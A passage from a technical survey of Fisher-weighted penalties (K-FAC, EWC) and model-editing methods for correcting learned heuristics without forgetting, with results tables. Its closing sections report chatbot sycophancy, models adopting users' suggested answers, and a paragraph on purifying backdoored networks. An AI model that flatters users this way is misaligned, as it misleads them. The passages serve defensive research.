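The omitted terms can be large in practice. McInerney, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Kronecker Factorization for Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting in Large-scale Medical Entity Linking*, shrank a text network's hidden layers from 768 units to 10 to compute its full Fisher matrix, which no longer fitted in memory at 20 units. They found large entries linking the last two layers, and K-FAC sets all of these to zero. Within layers, K-FAC reproduced only some of the pattern.

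### Correcting the eigenvalues

The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, repairs part of the independence error. The eigenvectors of a Fisher block are the directions in which weight changes have separate costs, with no interactions between them, and each eigenvalue is the sensitivity in one direction. For $A \otimes S$, every eigenvector combines one eigenvector $u_j$ of $A$ with one eigenvector $v_i$ of $S$, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the sensitivity in each one directly:

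$$\lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^\top g)^2\,(u_j^\top a)^2\big].$$

EK-FAC is a diagonal approximation in better-chosen coordinates. In the rare-feature example, it gives the correct value of 0.002. Among all matrices with K-FAC's eigenvectors, it is the closest to the true block in summed squared error. But it does not correct those eigenvectors if they are wrong, and it still omits interactions between layers.

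### Storage and computation

A layer in a large language model can have 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The two K-FAC factors for such a layer have 14,336² and 4,096² entries.

| Approximation for one layer | Values stored | Size at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 59 million | 0.23 GB |
| K-FAC | 222 million | 0.89 GB |
| EK-FAC | 281 million | 1.1 GB |
| Full block | 3.4 million billion | 14 million GB |

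K-FAC takes 3.8 times as much space as the diagonal here, and only twice as much for a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. The cost of computing the penalty rises more steeply. If $\Delta W$ is the change in the layer's weights, the penalty is half of

$$\delta^\top (A \otimes S)\,\delta = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W^\top S\,\Delta W A\big),$$

which the computer can evaluate without ever building the large matrix. For this layer it still takes about a trillion multiplications per training step, as many as sending 18,000 tokens through the layer. The diagonal penalty takes one or two multiplications per weight. Garg and colleagues keep the diagonal in their own method for this reason.

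The factors also make the inverse easy to compute, since the inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$. The best small step for a correction gradient $Q$ is then proportional to $-S^{-1} Q A^{-1}$. Movement along directions with eigenvalues near zero is barely penalized, so *Continual Learning with Extended Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2020) adds a small penalty that applies equally to movement in every direction away from the old weights. In the paper's tests, a small amount of this penalty helped slightly, but too much made the curvature estimate useless.

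### Tests against forgetting

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran the first test of K-FAC in continual learning. They trained a small network on 50 versions of the handwritten digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently. With the Kronecker penalty, average accuracy over all 50 tasks stayed above 90%, almost as high as for a network trained on all the data together. The diagonal penalty did clearly worse, although the paper shows its accuracy only in a graph.

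At each penalty strength $\lambda$ shown, the Kronecker version had higher accuracy than the diagonal on both the first task and the latest one, so a poorly chosen $\lambda$ doesn't explain the difference. At $\lambda = 3$ the Kronecker version did about equally well on old and new tasks, a balance the diagonal didn't achieve at any setting. At $\lambda = 100$ it retained the first task perfectly but could no longer learn new ones well. Recomputing the curvature for every old task at the current weights made no significant difference, so an outdated Fisher matrix did little harm in this case.

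On five different image collections, learned one after another, the margin was smaller. Average accuracy was 85.4% with the Kronecker penalty, 82.7% with a diagonal version of the same penalty and 83.0% with original EWC. Most of the gain came on the last two collections. On the final one, small colour photographs, the Kronecker version reached 59.1% and the diagonal 53.8%, while on the first they differed by less than a percentage point. The diagonal penalty mostly preserved the old tasks but left the network too little freedom to learn the new one, as expected when an approximation penalises harmless combinations of weight changes.

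McInerney and colleagues made the comparison on text. Their networks had to match medical terms in documents to entries in a standard vocabulary, using three datasets in different orders. For a network built from the first three layers of BERT, they report that K-FAC reduced forgetting by 51% on average and the diagonal approximation by 27%. Those figures are averages over six ordered pairs of datasets. K-FAC removed between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of the forgetting in four of the pairs, but almost none in the two that began with the smallest dataset.

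For example, when the network learned doctors' notes first and the smallest dataset second, its accuracy on the notes fell from 80.2% to 35.9% without a penalty, to 49.0% with the diagonal and to 75.0% with K-FAC. With the same two datasets in the opposite order, accuracy on the smallest one fell from 91.0% to 19.0% without a penalty, to 29.3% with the diagonal and to 24.9% with K-FAC. The same network did well on all three datasets when it trained on them together, so suitable weights existed, but neither penalty led training to them. Conflict between the tasks therefore doesn't explain this collapse.

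Lee and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect of the curvature estimate. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each example's activations using the other examples in the batch. K-FAC assumes that examples don't affect each other, so Lee and colleagues derived a version that accounts for the dependence. They trained a network on ImageNet and then on images of birds, cars and flowers. Afterwards, its ImageNet accuracy was 50.4% with ordinary K-FAC and 61.2% with the corrected version. When they also adjusted the balance between the penalty and the new-task loss during training, accuracy rose to 65.3% with ordinary K-FAC and 66.6% with the corrected version. The better estimate helped, but most of its advantage disappeared once the penalty strength suited each method. Language models seldom use batch normalisation, so this fault rarely affects them.

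### Diagonal and Kronecker penalties in fine-tuning

The most relevant comparison for chatbots is in *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Chen and Garner, 2024). They fine-tuned two language models with LoRA and applied the penalty to the change that LoRA's added matrices make to each full weight matrix. They measured forgetting by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) on text similar to the models' original training data. The table gives results after training the models to judge whether one sentence implies another.

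| Penalty | Small model: new task | Small model: old-text perplexity | Large model: new task | Large model: old-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 15.40 | – | 11.18 |
| None | 83.3% | 523.7 | 87.7% | 23.55 |
| Equal for all weights | 83.4% | 33.65 | 87.8% | 15.66 |
| Diagonal | 83.7% | 18.67 | 87.8% | 11.72 |
| K-FAC | 84.2% | 17.24 | 87.8% | 11.45 |

Loss on old text rose by 0.19 nats per token with the diagonal and 0.11 with K-FAC for the small model (350 million weights), and by 0.05 and 0.02 for the large model (1.3 billion). Replacing equal weighting with the Fisher diagonal brought most of the benefit, and K-FAC added a little. The gap between the diagonal and K-FAC was larger after the large model trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, when its perplexity on the old text was 13.45 with the diagonal and 11.55 with K-FAC. On one question-answering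 task, the diagonal did very slightly better.

Chen and Garner tried penalty strengths in steps of ten and chose the strongest that did not noticeably harm performance on the new task. On the small model, a stronger diagonal penalty lowered perplexity to 16.88, below K-FAC's perplexity at its chosen setting, but accuracy on the new task dropped to 82.0%. K-FAC's advantage is a better trade-off between perplexity and accuracy on the new task.

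K-FAC also needs more data than the diagonal. Reducing the number of examples from 20,000 to 20 raised the small model's perplexity after the sentence task from 17.24 to 21.39 with K-FAC, but did not noticeably change the diagonal's result. With 200 examples or more, K-FAC again did better than the diagonal. A developer with only a few protected prompts for a rare behaviour may therefore be better off with the diagonal.

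They found a larger difference when they adapted a speech synthesiser to one speaker with an Indian accent. The original model scored 0.293 for similarity to nine speakers with other accents. After LoRA training, it scored 0.203 with no penalty, 0.224 with the diagonal approximation and 0.280 with K-FAC. Similarity to the new speaker was nearly the same in all three cases.

A newer speech experiment found no clear benefit from K-FAC. On and Beigi (2026), in *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?*, adapted a speech recogniser from TED talks to company earnings calls. On the calls used for adaptation, the recogniser got 31.9% of words wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.3% with a reduced form of K-FAC and 35.2% with the diagonal approximation. None of these differences was statistically significant over five runs. Accuracy on a separate set of earnings calls improved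 under every method, so neither approximation had any forgetting to prevent.

On and Beigi sensibly conclude that developers should check for forgetting before adding a penalty. But they computed the Fisher factors on the TED talks and measured retention on earnings calls, so their results don't show whether either penalty preserved performance on the talks, as it was designed to do.

### From a damage budget to a projection

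*CrispEdit*, a paper of February 2026, uses K-FAC to edit facts in language models with billions of weights. It starts from a hard limit on damage:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\theta, \theta_0) \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $L_{\text{edit}}$ is the loss on the new facts, and $D$ measures change on the protected data. The researchers chose a limit over a penalty partly because there is usually far more protected data than edits, so evaluating a loss on the protected data during training would take a lot of compute. They compute the curvature once and can reuse it for later edits.

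Their $D$ is a Bregman divergence. For one example with output scores $f$, it is the actual change in loss minus the change that the loss's original slope would predict:

$$D = \ell(f_\theta) - \ell(f_{\theta_0}) - \nabla \ell(f_{\theta_0})\cdot(f_\theta - f_{\theta_0}).$$

When the fact-checker's probability for "refuted" drops from 0.9 to 0.8, its loss rises by 0.118 if the recorded label is "refuted". The rise predicted from the slope is 0.081, which leaves a difference of 0.037. If the recorded label is "supported", the loss falls by 0.693 and the predicted fall is 0.730, so the difference is again 0.037. This difference equals the KL divergence between the old and new answers. The two are always equal for the usual language-model loss, because the label affects only the part of the loss change that cancels when the prediction is subtracted. To second order, this budget is therefore the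 familiar $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$.

The researchers then replace the budget with a projection. They find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ for each layer they edit and rank the combined directions by eigenvalue. They block just enough of the most sensitive directions to account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total curvature. Suppose $A$ has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and $S$ has eigenvalues 5 and 0.1. The four products are 50, 5, 1 and 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.7$, they block only the first direction, which accounts for 89% of the total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they also block the second.

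For a layer with edit gradient $Q$, the projected gradient is

$$Q_{\text{proj}} = U_S\big[(U_S^\top Q\, U_A)\odot M\big]U_A^\top ,$$

where the columns of $U_A$ and $U_S$ are the eigenvectors. The inner product rewrites the gradient in terms of the combined directions. The mask $M$ contains a 0 for each blocked direction and a 1 for each of the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The outer matrices then turn the result back into changes to ordinary weights. The computer never needs to store the full projection matrix.

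The projection does not enforce the original budget, because $\gamma$ determines which directions are open but does not limit how far the weights can move along them. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the most sensitive open direction has an eigenvalue of 1, so the quadratic formula gives up to 0.005 nats for a move of length 0.1 and up to 2 nats for a move of length 2. Only the learning rate and the length of training keep such moves short. Adam, the optimiser used in the experiments, may weaken the constraint further because it rescales each weight's update separately, which can tilt a projected gradient back towards blocked directions.

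To test the curvature estimates, the researchers used LeNet-5, an image network small enough for exact calculations. It first learned handwritten digits to 99% accuracy, then learned to classify pictures of clothing under projections based on five matrices. They varied $\gamma$ and compared how much digit accuracy each projection gave up for clothing accuracy. The Hessian, the exact curvature of the digit loss, gave a good trade-off. The Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for this kind of loss, did nearly as well. K-FAC and EK-FAC both gave results reasonably close to Gauss-Newton's, with no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction. A projection based only on the input activations did worse. The test did not include a diagonal approximation, so it supports using K-FAC in place of the exact matrix but doesn't show how much K-FAC improves on a diagonal.

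### MEMIT and AlphaEdit as constrained editors

MEMIT, a well-known method for editing facts, uses half of the K-FAC approximation. It finds layers that store facts about a subject, then solves a least-squares problem to make these layers give new outputs for the edited facts while changing their outputs on ordinary text as little as possible. The penalty for changing a layer's weights by $\Delta W$ is $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W A\,\Delta W^\top)$, which is the K-FAC penalty without $S$. MEMIT therefore treats output changes of the same size as equally harmful, regardless of how they affect later layers.

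AlphaEdit turns the same idea into a hard constraint. It allows only weight changes with $\Delta W a = 0$ for every protected activation $a$, so the layer's outputs on the protected data stay the same.

*CrispEdit* includes a proof that AlphaEdit's constraint is stricter than a curvature constraint on the same layer. If $\Delta W a = 0$, nothing after the layer changes, so the model's outputs don't change to first order and $\delta^\top F\delta = 0$. The converse is false. Suppose the layer has two output units and the rest of the network doesn't use the second. Changing the second unit's weights then does no damage, but AlphaEdit rules it out whenever the protected data activate those weights. The curvature constraint allows it because $S$ is zero for that unit.

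If the other layers stay fixed, a weight change that satisfies the stricter constraint, $\Delta W a = 0$, leaves the protected outputs exactly the same, however large the change is. A zero in the Fisher matrix guarantees only that small changes do little harm. The curvature constraint therefore allows more weight changes but relies more on the quadratic approximation.

Neither guarantee is exact in practice. With enough protected data, the activations span nearly every input direction, and almost no weight change satisfies AlphaEdit's condition. AlphaEdit then has to leave the weaker directions unprotected, as the K-FAC projection does. The proof compares the exact constraints and doesn't cover these relaxed ones.

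### What 3,000 edits did

The main experiments edit LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, using factors computed on Wikipedia text for five layers. They teach the model new answers to 3,000 questions from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. Reliability is the percentage of those questions that the model answers as taught, according to an AI judge. "With context" means that the prompt uses a question-and-answer format. The other columns are benchmark scores for general knowledge (MMLU), following instructions (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC-C).

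| Method | Reliability with context | Reliability without | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 58.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 54.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 40.5 |
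| K-FAC projection | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 55.0 |

The K-FAC projection taught the most new facts and kept benchmark scores close to their original values. It took about four minutes with stored curvature, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer without curvature preserved benchmark scores just as well, but many of its edits failed without the question-and-answer format.

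Protecting general abilities also made the edits work better, but only when the models wrote freely. On an easier test, which supplies the correct preceding words as the model answers, ordinary fine-tuning and the K-FAC projection both scored 99.1. When writing freely after ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered a question about a bird's conservation status with "endangered species" and then kept repeating the phrase.

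Part of the lead comes from the choice of $\gamma$. The table shows results at 0.7, which gave the highest reliability of the seven values the researchers tried. At 0.9, the value they use for their other two datasets, reliability was 71.2 with context and 48.0 without, about the same as AlphaEdit, but with far less damage to benchmark scores. At 0.99, reliability with context fell to 37.8 because the projection blocked too much of the edit. On CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 constrained the edit too little, and the GSM8K score dropped from 73.5 to 43.5.

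The paper reports an average loss of ability below 1%, but scores on single tests changed more. For the ZsRE edits, the average over the four benchmarks in the table and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 0.4 points. The ARC-C score fell by 3 points, and a 2.5-point rise on GSM8K offset most of that. Each test has 200 questions, so 3 points is six questions, and a score near 58% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The fall may be due to chance, but a test this small could also miss a real loss of several points.

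On a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same number of ZsRE edits lowered IFEval from 48.3 to 32.8, ARC-C from 52.0 to 42.0 and MMLU from 61.9 to 57.8, while GSM8K held steady. Fine-tuning one chosen layer did less harm to the three scores that fell, but it taught the model fewer facts.

### Several edits or several protected behaviours

A second version of the method applies edits in batches and adds each batch to the protected data by averaging its factors into the stored ones. Its reliability was 71.1 with context and 72.8 without, and the GSM8K score after editing was 74.0. This version is the fairer comparison with AlphaEdit, which also applies edits sequentially, and the K-FAC method still performs better.

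Averaging factors is convenient but inexact. Suppose a developer wants to protect refusals, with factors $A_1$ and $S_1$, and general knowledge, with factors $A_2$ and $S_2$. The correct average of the two matrices is $\tfrac12(A_1\otimes S_1 + A_2\otimes S_2)$. Averaging the factors first gives

$$\tfrac14\big(A_1\otimes S_1 + A_2\otimes S_2 + A_1\otimes S_2 + A_2\otimes S_1\big).$$

The last two terms pair the activations of one behaviour with the gradients of the other. If the behaviours share neither activations nor gradients, each receives half the protection it should, and the rest goes to combinations that matter to neither behaviour. Keeping separate factors avoids this, but storage then grows with the number of behaviours. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) accept a merged approximation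 to keep storage constant when they combine many fine-tuned models.

Reliability also depended on which tokens the researchers used to compute the K-FAC factors for earlier edits. It was 12 when they used only the answers, as in the fine-tuning itself, and 71.1 when they included the question tokens. They suspect that K-FAC's assumption that tokens are independent caused the problem, but they are not sure.

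### Facts are easier to isolate than heuristics

Correcting sycophancy requires a broader change than a factual edit, which changes the answer to one question and its paraphrases. The correction has to change how the model responds to false assertions on any subject, including subjects absent from the correction data, without changing how it responds to true ones. The paper lists removing harmful outputs as future work and does not test any heuristics.

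The results reported for the K-FAC projection show damage close to the edits, where a correction is most likely to cause it. CounterFact's specificity test checks whether facts related to the edited ones stay the same. The original model scored 89.4. After 3,000 edits, it scored 47.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, 55.2 with the K-FAC projection and 69.1 with AlphaEdit. The K-FAC projection kept general benchmark scores almost intact but protected related facts much less well. AlphaEdit's stricter constraint protected those facts better, despite its heavy losses elsewhere.

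## Does it work when the target is a heuristic?

In the most direct test of EWC against a heuristic, done in 2020 and published in 2021, Thorne and Vlachos used it to correct fact-checking models that judged claims by their wording and neglected the evidence. The models were small classifiers that chose among three labels, much simpler than a chatbot. But they had learned the shortcut from ordinary training data, and the researchers measured both the correction and the damage it caused.

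### Correcting the fact-checkers

The correction data came from Schuster and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, in which each claim appears with one passage that supports it and another that refutes it. About 700 examples were used for correction and about 700 for testing.

Thorne and Vlachos trained each model on FEVER from five random starting points. They then fine-tuned it with no penalty, with a penalty of equal strength on every weight, or with EWC. For EWC, they computed the empirical Fisher from 2,000 original examples before each pass through the correction data. This took about 25 seconds each time for BERT and RoBERTa, a stronger model of similar size, and the fine-tuning took under two and a half minutes.

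| Training | BERT: original task | BERT: counterfactual test | RoBERTa: original task | RoBERTa: counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 86.88% | 74.77% | 88.12% | 78.34% |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 78.82% | 87.07% | 82.51% | 91.01% |
| Fine-tuning, equal penalty | 79.90% | 86.66% | 83.14% | 90.98% |
| Fine-tuning, EWC | 82.23% | 85.11% | 85.12% | 89.63% |
| Retraining on merged data | 86.87% | 79.24% | 88.11% | 87.03% |

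Plain fine-tuning lowered BERT's performance on the original task by 8.1 points and EWC lowered it by 4.7, so EWC avoided about two fifths of the damage. The equal penalty avoided about an eighth. EWC's correction was 2 points smaller than the 12.3 points from plain fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, EWC avoided nearly half of the damage, and its correction was 1.4 points smaller.

The other two models were versions of ESIM, an older kind of network, with different word representations. EWC again avoided just over 40% of the damage, and for one of the models the correction was slightly better than with plain fine-tuning. For that model, the equal penalty did more damage than no penalty.

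The paper describes the loss of correction as not statistically significant, but its table marks BERT's loss as significant. Two points is also much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about half a point.

Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to a mismatch in the labels. FEVER has three, but the counterfactual pairs use only "supported" and "refuted". A model can therefore improve on the correction data by never answering "not enough information", even though that is the correct answer for a large share of ordinary claims. Some of the damage came from this gap in the correction data, and adding a few ordinary claims with the missing label might have prevented it. The counterfactual test also lacks that label, so a model could score higher just by dropping it, without using the evidence any better.

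### Damage at equal correction

EWC gave up some correction, so its lower damage could simply mean that it changed the model less, as a lower learning rate would. On BERT, EWC kept 84% of the correction from plain fine-tuning. If damage is proportional to correction, plain fine-tuning at a lower learning rate would avoid 16% of the damage for the same correction as EWC. If damage is proportional to the square of the correction, it would avoid 29%. EWC avoided 42%, so it probably did more than slow the training down.

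Thorne and Vlachos tested this by training many versions of BERT and ESIM with different settings and plotting each version's accuracy on the original task against its accuracy on the counterfactual test. For each method, they drew a Pareto frontier, a line through the versions that no other version beat on both measures. EWC's frontier lay above that of plain fine-tuning for both models, so the best EWC version had forgotten less at the same level of correction.

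The comparison somewhat favours EWC, because the researchers tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength for it but only three learning rates for plain fine-tuning, which gave EWC more chances of a lucky result. The plot also leaves out the equal penalty, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the Fisher weights. One ESIM model provides a nearly like-for-like comparison. With the equal penalty, it scored 73.3% on both the counterfactual test and the original task. With EWC, it scored 73.2% on the counterfactual test and 74.6% on the original task, so the Fisher weights improved its accuracy on the original task by about 1.3 points.

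However, the table may understate what EWC can do. Thorne and Vlachos chose the learning rate, the number of passes and the penalty strength $\lambda$ by accuracy on the correction data alone, so their selection did not reward keeping the original skill. A developer who also scored the original skill could have chosen a stronger penalty.

### Retraining on merged data

The simplest alternative is to add the 700 correction examples to the original training data and retrain the model from the start. This did almost no damage to any of the four models. It corrected BERT by only 4.5 points, compared with 12.3 for fine-tuning, and RoBERTa by 8.7 points, compared with 12.7. For RoBERTa, retraining scored 2.6 points lower than EWC on the counterfactual test and 3 points higher on the original task. A developer who valued the two scores equally would have no clear reason to prefer EWC for RoBERTa,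 although retraining's results varied more between runs.

Thorne and Vlachos think the correction was weaker because the 700 examples made up less than 1% of the merged data. Repeating them more often might have helped, but the paper reports no such test. The greater obstacle for a chatbot is that retraining a large model costs far more than fine-tuning it.

Another approach makes the shortcut less useful during the original training. A product of experts, for example, multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a second model that is given only the claim. The second model already captures what the claim's wording can predict, so learning the same patterns in the main model adds little to the combined prediction. Thorne and Vlachos found that fine-tuning after such training improved results on both tests, so the two methods can be combined.

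### A correction set with only one answer

Thorne and Vlachos also fine-tuned ESIM on antonyms and numerical reasoning, two weaknesses in judging whether one sentence implies another. They chose these because earlier work had found that fine-tuning on them caused forgetting.

Every example in the antonym set is labeled "contradiction", so a model can fit the set perfectly by always predicting that label, and nothing in the correction loss favors a subtler solution. Without EWC, ESIM did this, and its accuracy on MultiNLI, the original task, fell to just above chance, which is about a third for three labels.

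With a suitable penalty, ESIM still scored nearly 100% on the antonym test and lost less on MultiNLI. This makes sense, because a general shift towards "contradiction" changes the answers to most of the original examples, so the penalty discourages it. But the test score is weak evidence of a correction, because every test example also has the label "contradiction". The network may have learned about antonyms, or it may have replaced one heuristic with another by learning to recognise the computer-generated sentences in the set.

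The numerical set had a more balanced mix of labels and did less damage. MultiNLI accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.4% with plain fine-tuning and to 76.8% with EWC, so EWC avoided just over half of the drop. But ESIM needed more correction examples to learn the new skill when it trained with EWC.

The researchers left out HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test for word-overlap rules and similar syntactic shortcuts, because models can reach high accuracy on it without forgetting. Some of the best-known heuristics can therefore be corrected without a constraint. The experiments cover only cases in which fine-tuning was already known to do harm, so they can't show how often a typical correction would benefit from EWC.

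### Why the penalty can seem to have no effect

A developer who tries EWC on a pretrained language model with an ordinary penalty strength may see no effect. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Mitigating the Diminishing Effect of Elastic Weight Consolidation*, trained BERT on MultiNLI and then on FEVER. Penalty strengths ($\lambda$) from 1 to 10,000 did nothing to prevent forgetting. The penalty began to work at 100,000 and gave the best average accuracy at 10 million, the value Thorne and Vlachos had also chosen for BERT.

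This happens because a well-trained model has tiny Fisher values. In this experiment, 86% of the non-zero values were below 10⁻¹⁰. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi propose two ways to rescale the penalty. The first takes the square root of the whole sum. The second replaces squares with absolute values, which makes the penalty $\lambda\sum_i g_i|\delta_i|$, where $g_i$ is the average size of the gradient for weight $i$.

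| Training | MultiNLI (old task) | FEVER (new task) | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI only | 83.9% | 67.7% | – |
| Then FEVER, no penalty | 74.9% | 88.2% | – |
| Then FEVER, equal penalty | 75.9% | 88.0% | 0.01 |
| Then FEVER, EWC | 79.3% | 86.3% | 10,000,000 |
| Then FEVER, square root | 78.7% | 86.8% | 1,000 |
| Then FEVER, absolute values | 78.7% | 87.2% | 1 |
| Both mixed from the start | 83.9% | 87.8% | – |

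Rescaling makes $\lambda$ easier to tune but hardly changes the results. For the square root, the mathematics explains why. The gradient of the new penalty is

$$\nabla\Big(\lambda\sqrt{\delta^\top F\,\delta}\Big) = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\delta^\top F\,\delta}}\;F\delta ,$$

which is the gradient of the EWC penalty with a different $\lambda$. Wherever training with the square root settles away from the old weights, ordinary EWC with that other $\lambda$ would also be in balance. The square root therefore offers no new compromise between old and new tasks, although training may take a different route. The absolute-value penalty is a real change, because it can hold a weight exactly at its old value when the new task pulls on it only weakly.

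EWC therefore still has an effect in pretrained models, but its penalty strength, $\lambda$, must match the scale of the Fisher values. Researchers have to search for the right strength. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), for example, leaves the Fisher values unscaled and tries $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 40,000.

The table also gives better evidence for the Fisher weights than Thorne and Vlachos's experiment did. When each penalty was tuned for the best average accuracy, EWC avoided about half of the forgetting, while the equal penalty avoided about a ninth.

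Another experiment by Kruengkrai and Yamagishi resembles a correction on a much larger scale. VitaminC pairs claims with nearly identical passages that lead to different labels, so a model can do well only by reading the evidence closely. Training a FEVER model on 249,000 of these examples raised its VitaminC accuracy from 59.7% to 84.4% but lowered its FEVER accuracy from 87.4% to 75.8%. With EWC, FEVER accuracy still fell to 78.2%, so EWC prevented only about a fifth of the loss. Training on both datasets from the start gave 87.5% on FEVER and 83.3% on VitaminC. This supports the idea that the merged data in the earlier study contained too few correction examples.

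The larger correction didn't improve accuracy on Schuster and colleagues' counterfactual test either. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.3% when the model learned from VitaminC second, with or without EWC, and rose to 79.0% when it learned from both datasets together.

### Gender in translation

Machine translation offers another test with a heuristic that arose naturally. In "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", "she" refers to the doctor, so a German translation needs the feminine *Ärztin*. A system trained mostly on examples of male doctors may write *Arzt* instead. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) corrected this with 388 sentences of the form "The engineer finished her work", balanced between "his" and "her".

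They measured gender accuracy on 3,888 harder sentences, each mentioning two people, and general quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations.

| System | German: BLEU | German: gender accuracy | Spanish: BLEU | Spanish: gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 42.7 | 60.1% | 27.8 | 49.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 36.5 | 85.3% | 25.3 | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3% | 26.7 | 68.6% |
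| EWC | 42.2 | 74.2% | 27.2 | 67.8% |
| Restricted rewriting | 42.5 | 81.7% | 27.7 | 68.4% |

In German, EWC avoided more than 90% of the damage from full fine-tuning but achieved only 56% of the correction. Fine-tuning that is stopped early is a fairer baseline. Compared with that, EWC roughly halved the loss of translation quality in Spanish and lost less than a point of gender accuracy, with similar results in Hebrew. In German, it reduced the quality loss from 1.9 BLEU to 0.5 but lost 4 points of gender accuracy.

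Restricted rewriting, in the last row, did better than EWC in both languages without constraining the weights. The original model first translates the sentence. A program then lists the versions of that translation that differ only in grammatical gender, and the fully fine-tuned model picks one, so it can change only the gendered forms, however much it has forgotten. For Hebrew, where the original model was much weaker, restricted rewriting did slightly less damage than EWC but also corrected slightly less.

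This method works because Saunders and Byrne could specify in advance everything the correction was allowed to change. Doing the same for sycophancy would be hard, since a reply that disagrees with the user may share almost nothing with one that agrees.

Other work on social bias limits forgetting without EWC. Another team fine-tuned a translator on gender-balanced text mixed with general text, according to the survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). A second survey, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), describes a correction that froze more than 99% of a model's weights. *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that further training on gender-neutral text made the language model RoBERTa forget, and proposes training a small set of added prompt values instead.

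### When the penalty protects the shortcut

Planting a shortcut in a model lets researchers check how much of the heuristic remains after correction. In *Selective Forgetting of Deep Networks at a Finer Level than Samples*, Hayase, Yasutomi and Katoh (2020) added a mark, such as a pattern of white tiles, to every training image of one class. Small image classifiers learned to treat the mark as a sign of that class. The researchers then corrected the classifiers by training them on clean images of the class and marked images with random labels, using an EWC penalty.

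Training on the clean images alone caused catastrophic forgetting of the other classes, and the penalty prevented it. But the model still partly relied on the shortcut. When the researchers put the mark on images of other classes, accuracy improved only to around 50%. On a harder set of colour photographs, accuracy improved only slightly for some marks.

Hayase and colleagues blame the Fisher matrix, which they think contained information about the shortcut and so protected it. This is plausible but not certain, because their formula for the matrix includes the marked images, while their description of the experiments says they left that class out. If they did leave it out, the penalty could still have protected the shortcut through weights it shared with the other classes.

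*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) examines that situation in small networks. When different units specialise in different tasks, EWC can hold some in place and leave others free to change. When they don't specialise, the Fisher values can't separate the weights that should move from those that should stay. A strong penalty then blocks new learning, and a weak one allows forgetting.

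Researchers have also used Fisher information to remove backdoors, which are associations that an attacker plants so that a trigger in the input produces a chosen output. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, found that backdoored networks sit in sharper minima than clean ones, meaning that their loss rises faster as the weights move. Their method uses Fisher information both to move the network to a flatter region and to discourage changes to weights that matter for clean data. They report better results than earlier defences across 14 attacks. Because the method does both, its success isn't direct evidence that discouraging those changes works on its own.

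### The missing test on sycophancy

Since 2025, no one appears to have published a test of a Fisher-weighted penalty against sycophancy or another unsafe heuristic in a chatbot. Recent corrections instead limit side effects through methods such as KL penalties, the choice of training examples and reward design.

The closest test is the experiment in which Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 weights to zero. To choose them, they gave each weight a preservation score, which closely resembles an EWC penalty. Let $s$ be the slope of the loss on a protected example with respect to a weight $w$. With the empirical Fisher, the EWC penalty for setting that weight to zero would be ½ × the average of $(ws)^2$. The preservation score is the average of $|ws|$. The researchers excluded the weights with the highest scores, then zeroed those that most supported sycophancy among the rest.

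Their protected data contained neutral factual questions and general instructions. The researchers left out corrections from reliable sources to see whether the models would become less willing to accept them, and they did. Including such corrections might have preserved that willingness, but it might also have preserved the sycophancy.

The two behaviours are also correlated in models without this alteration. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%.

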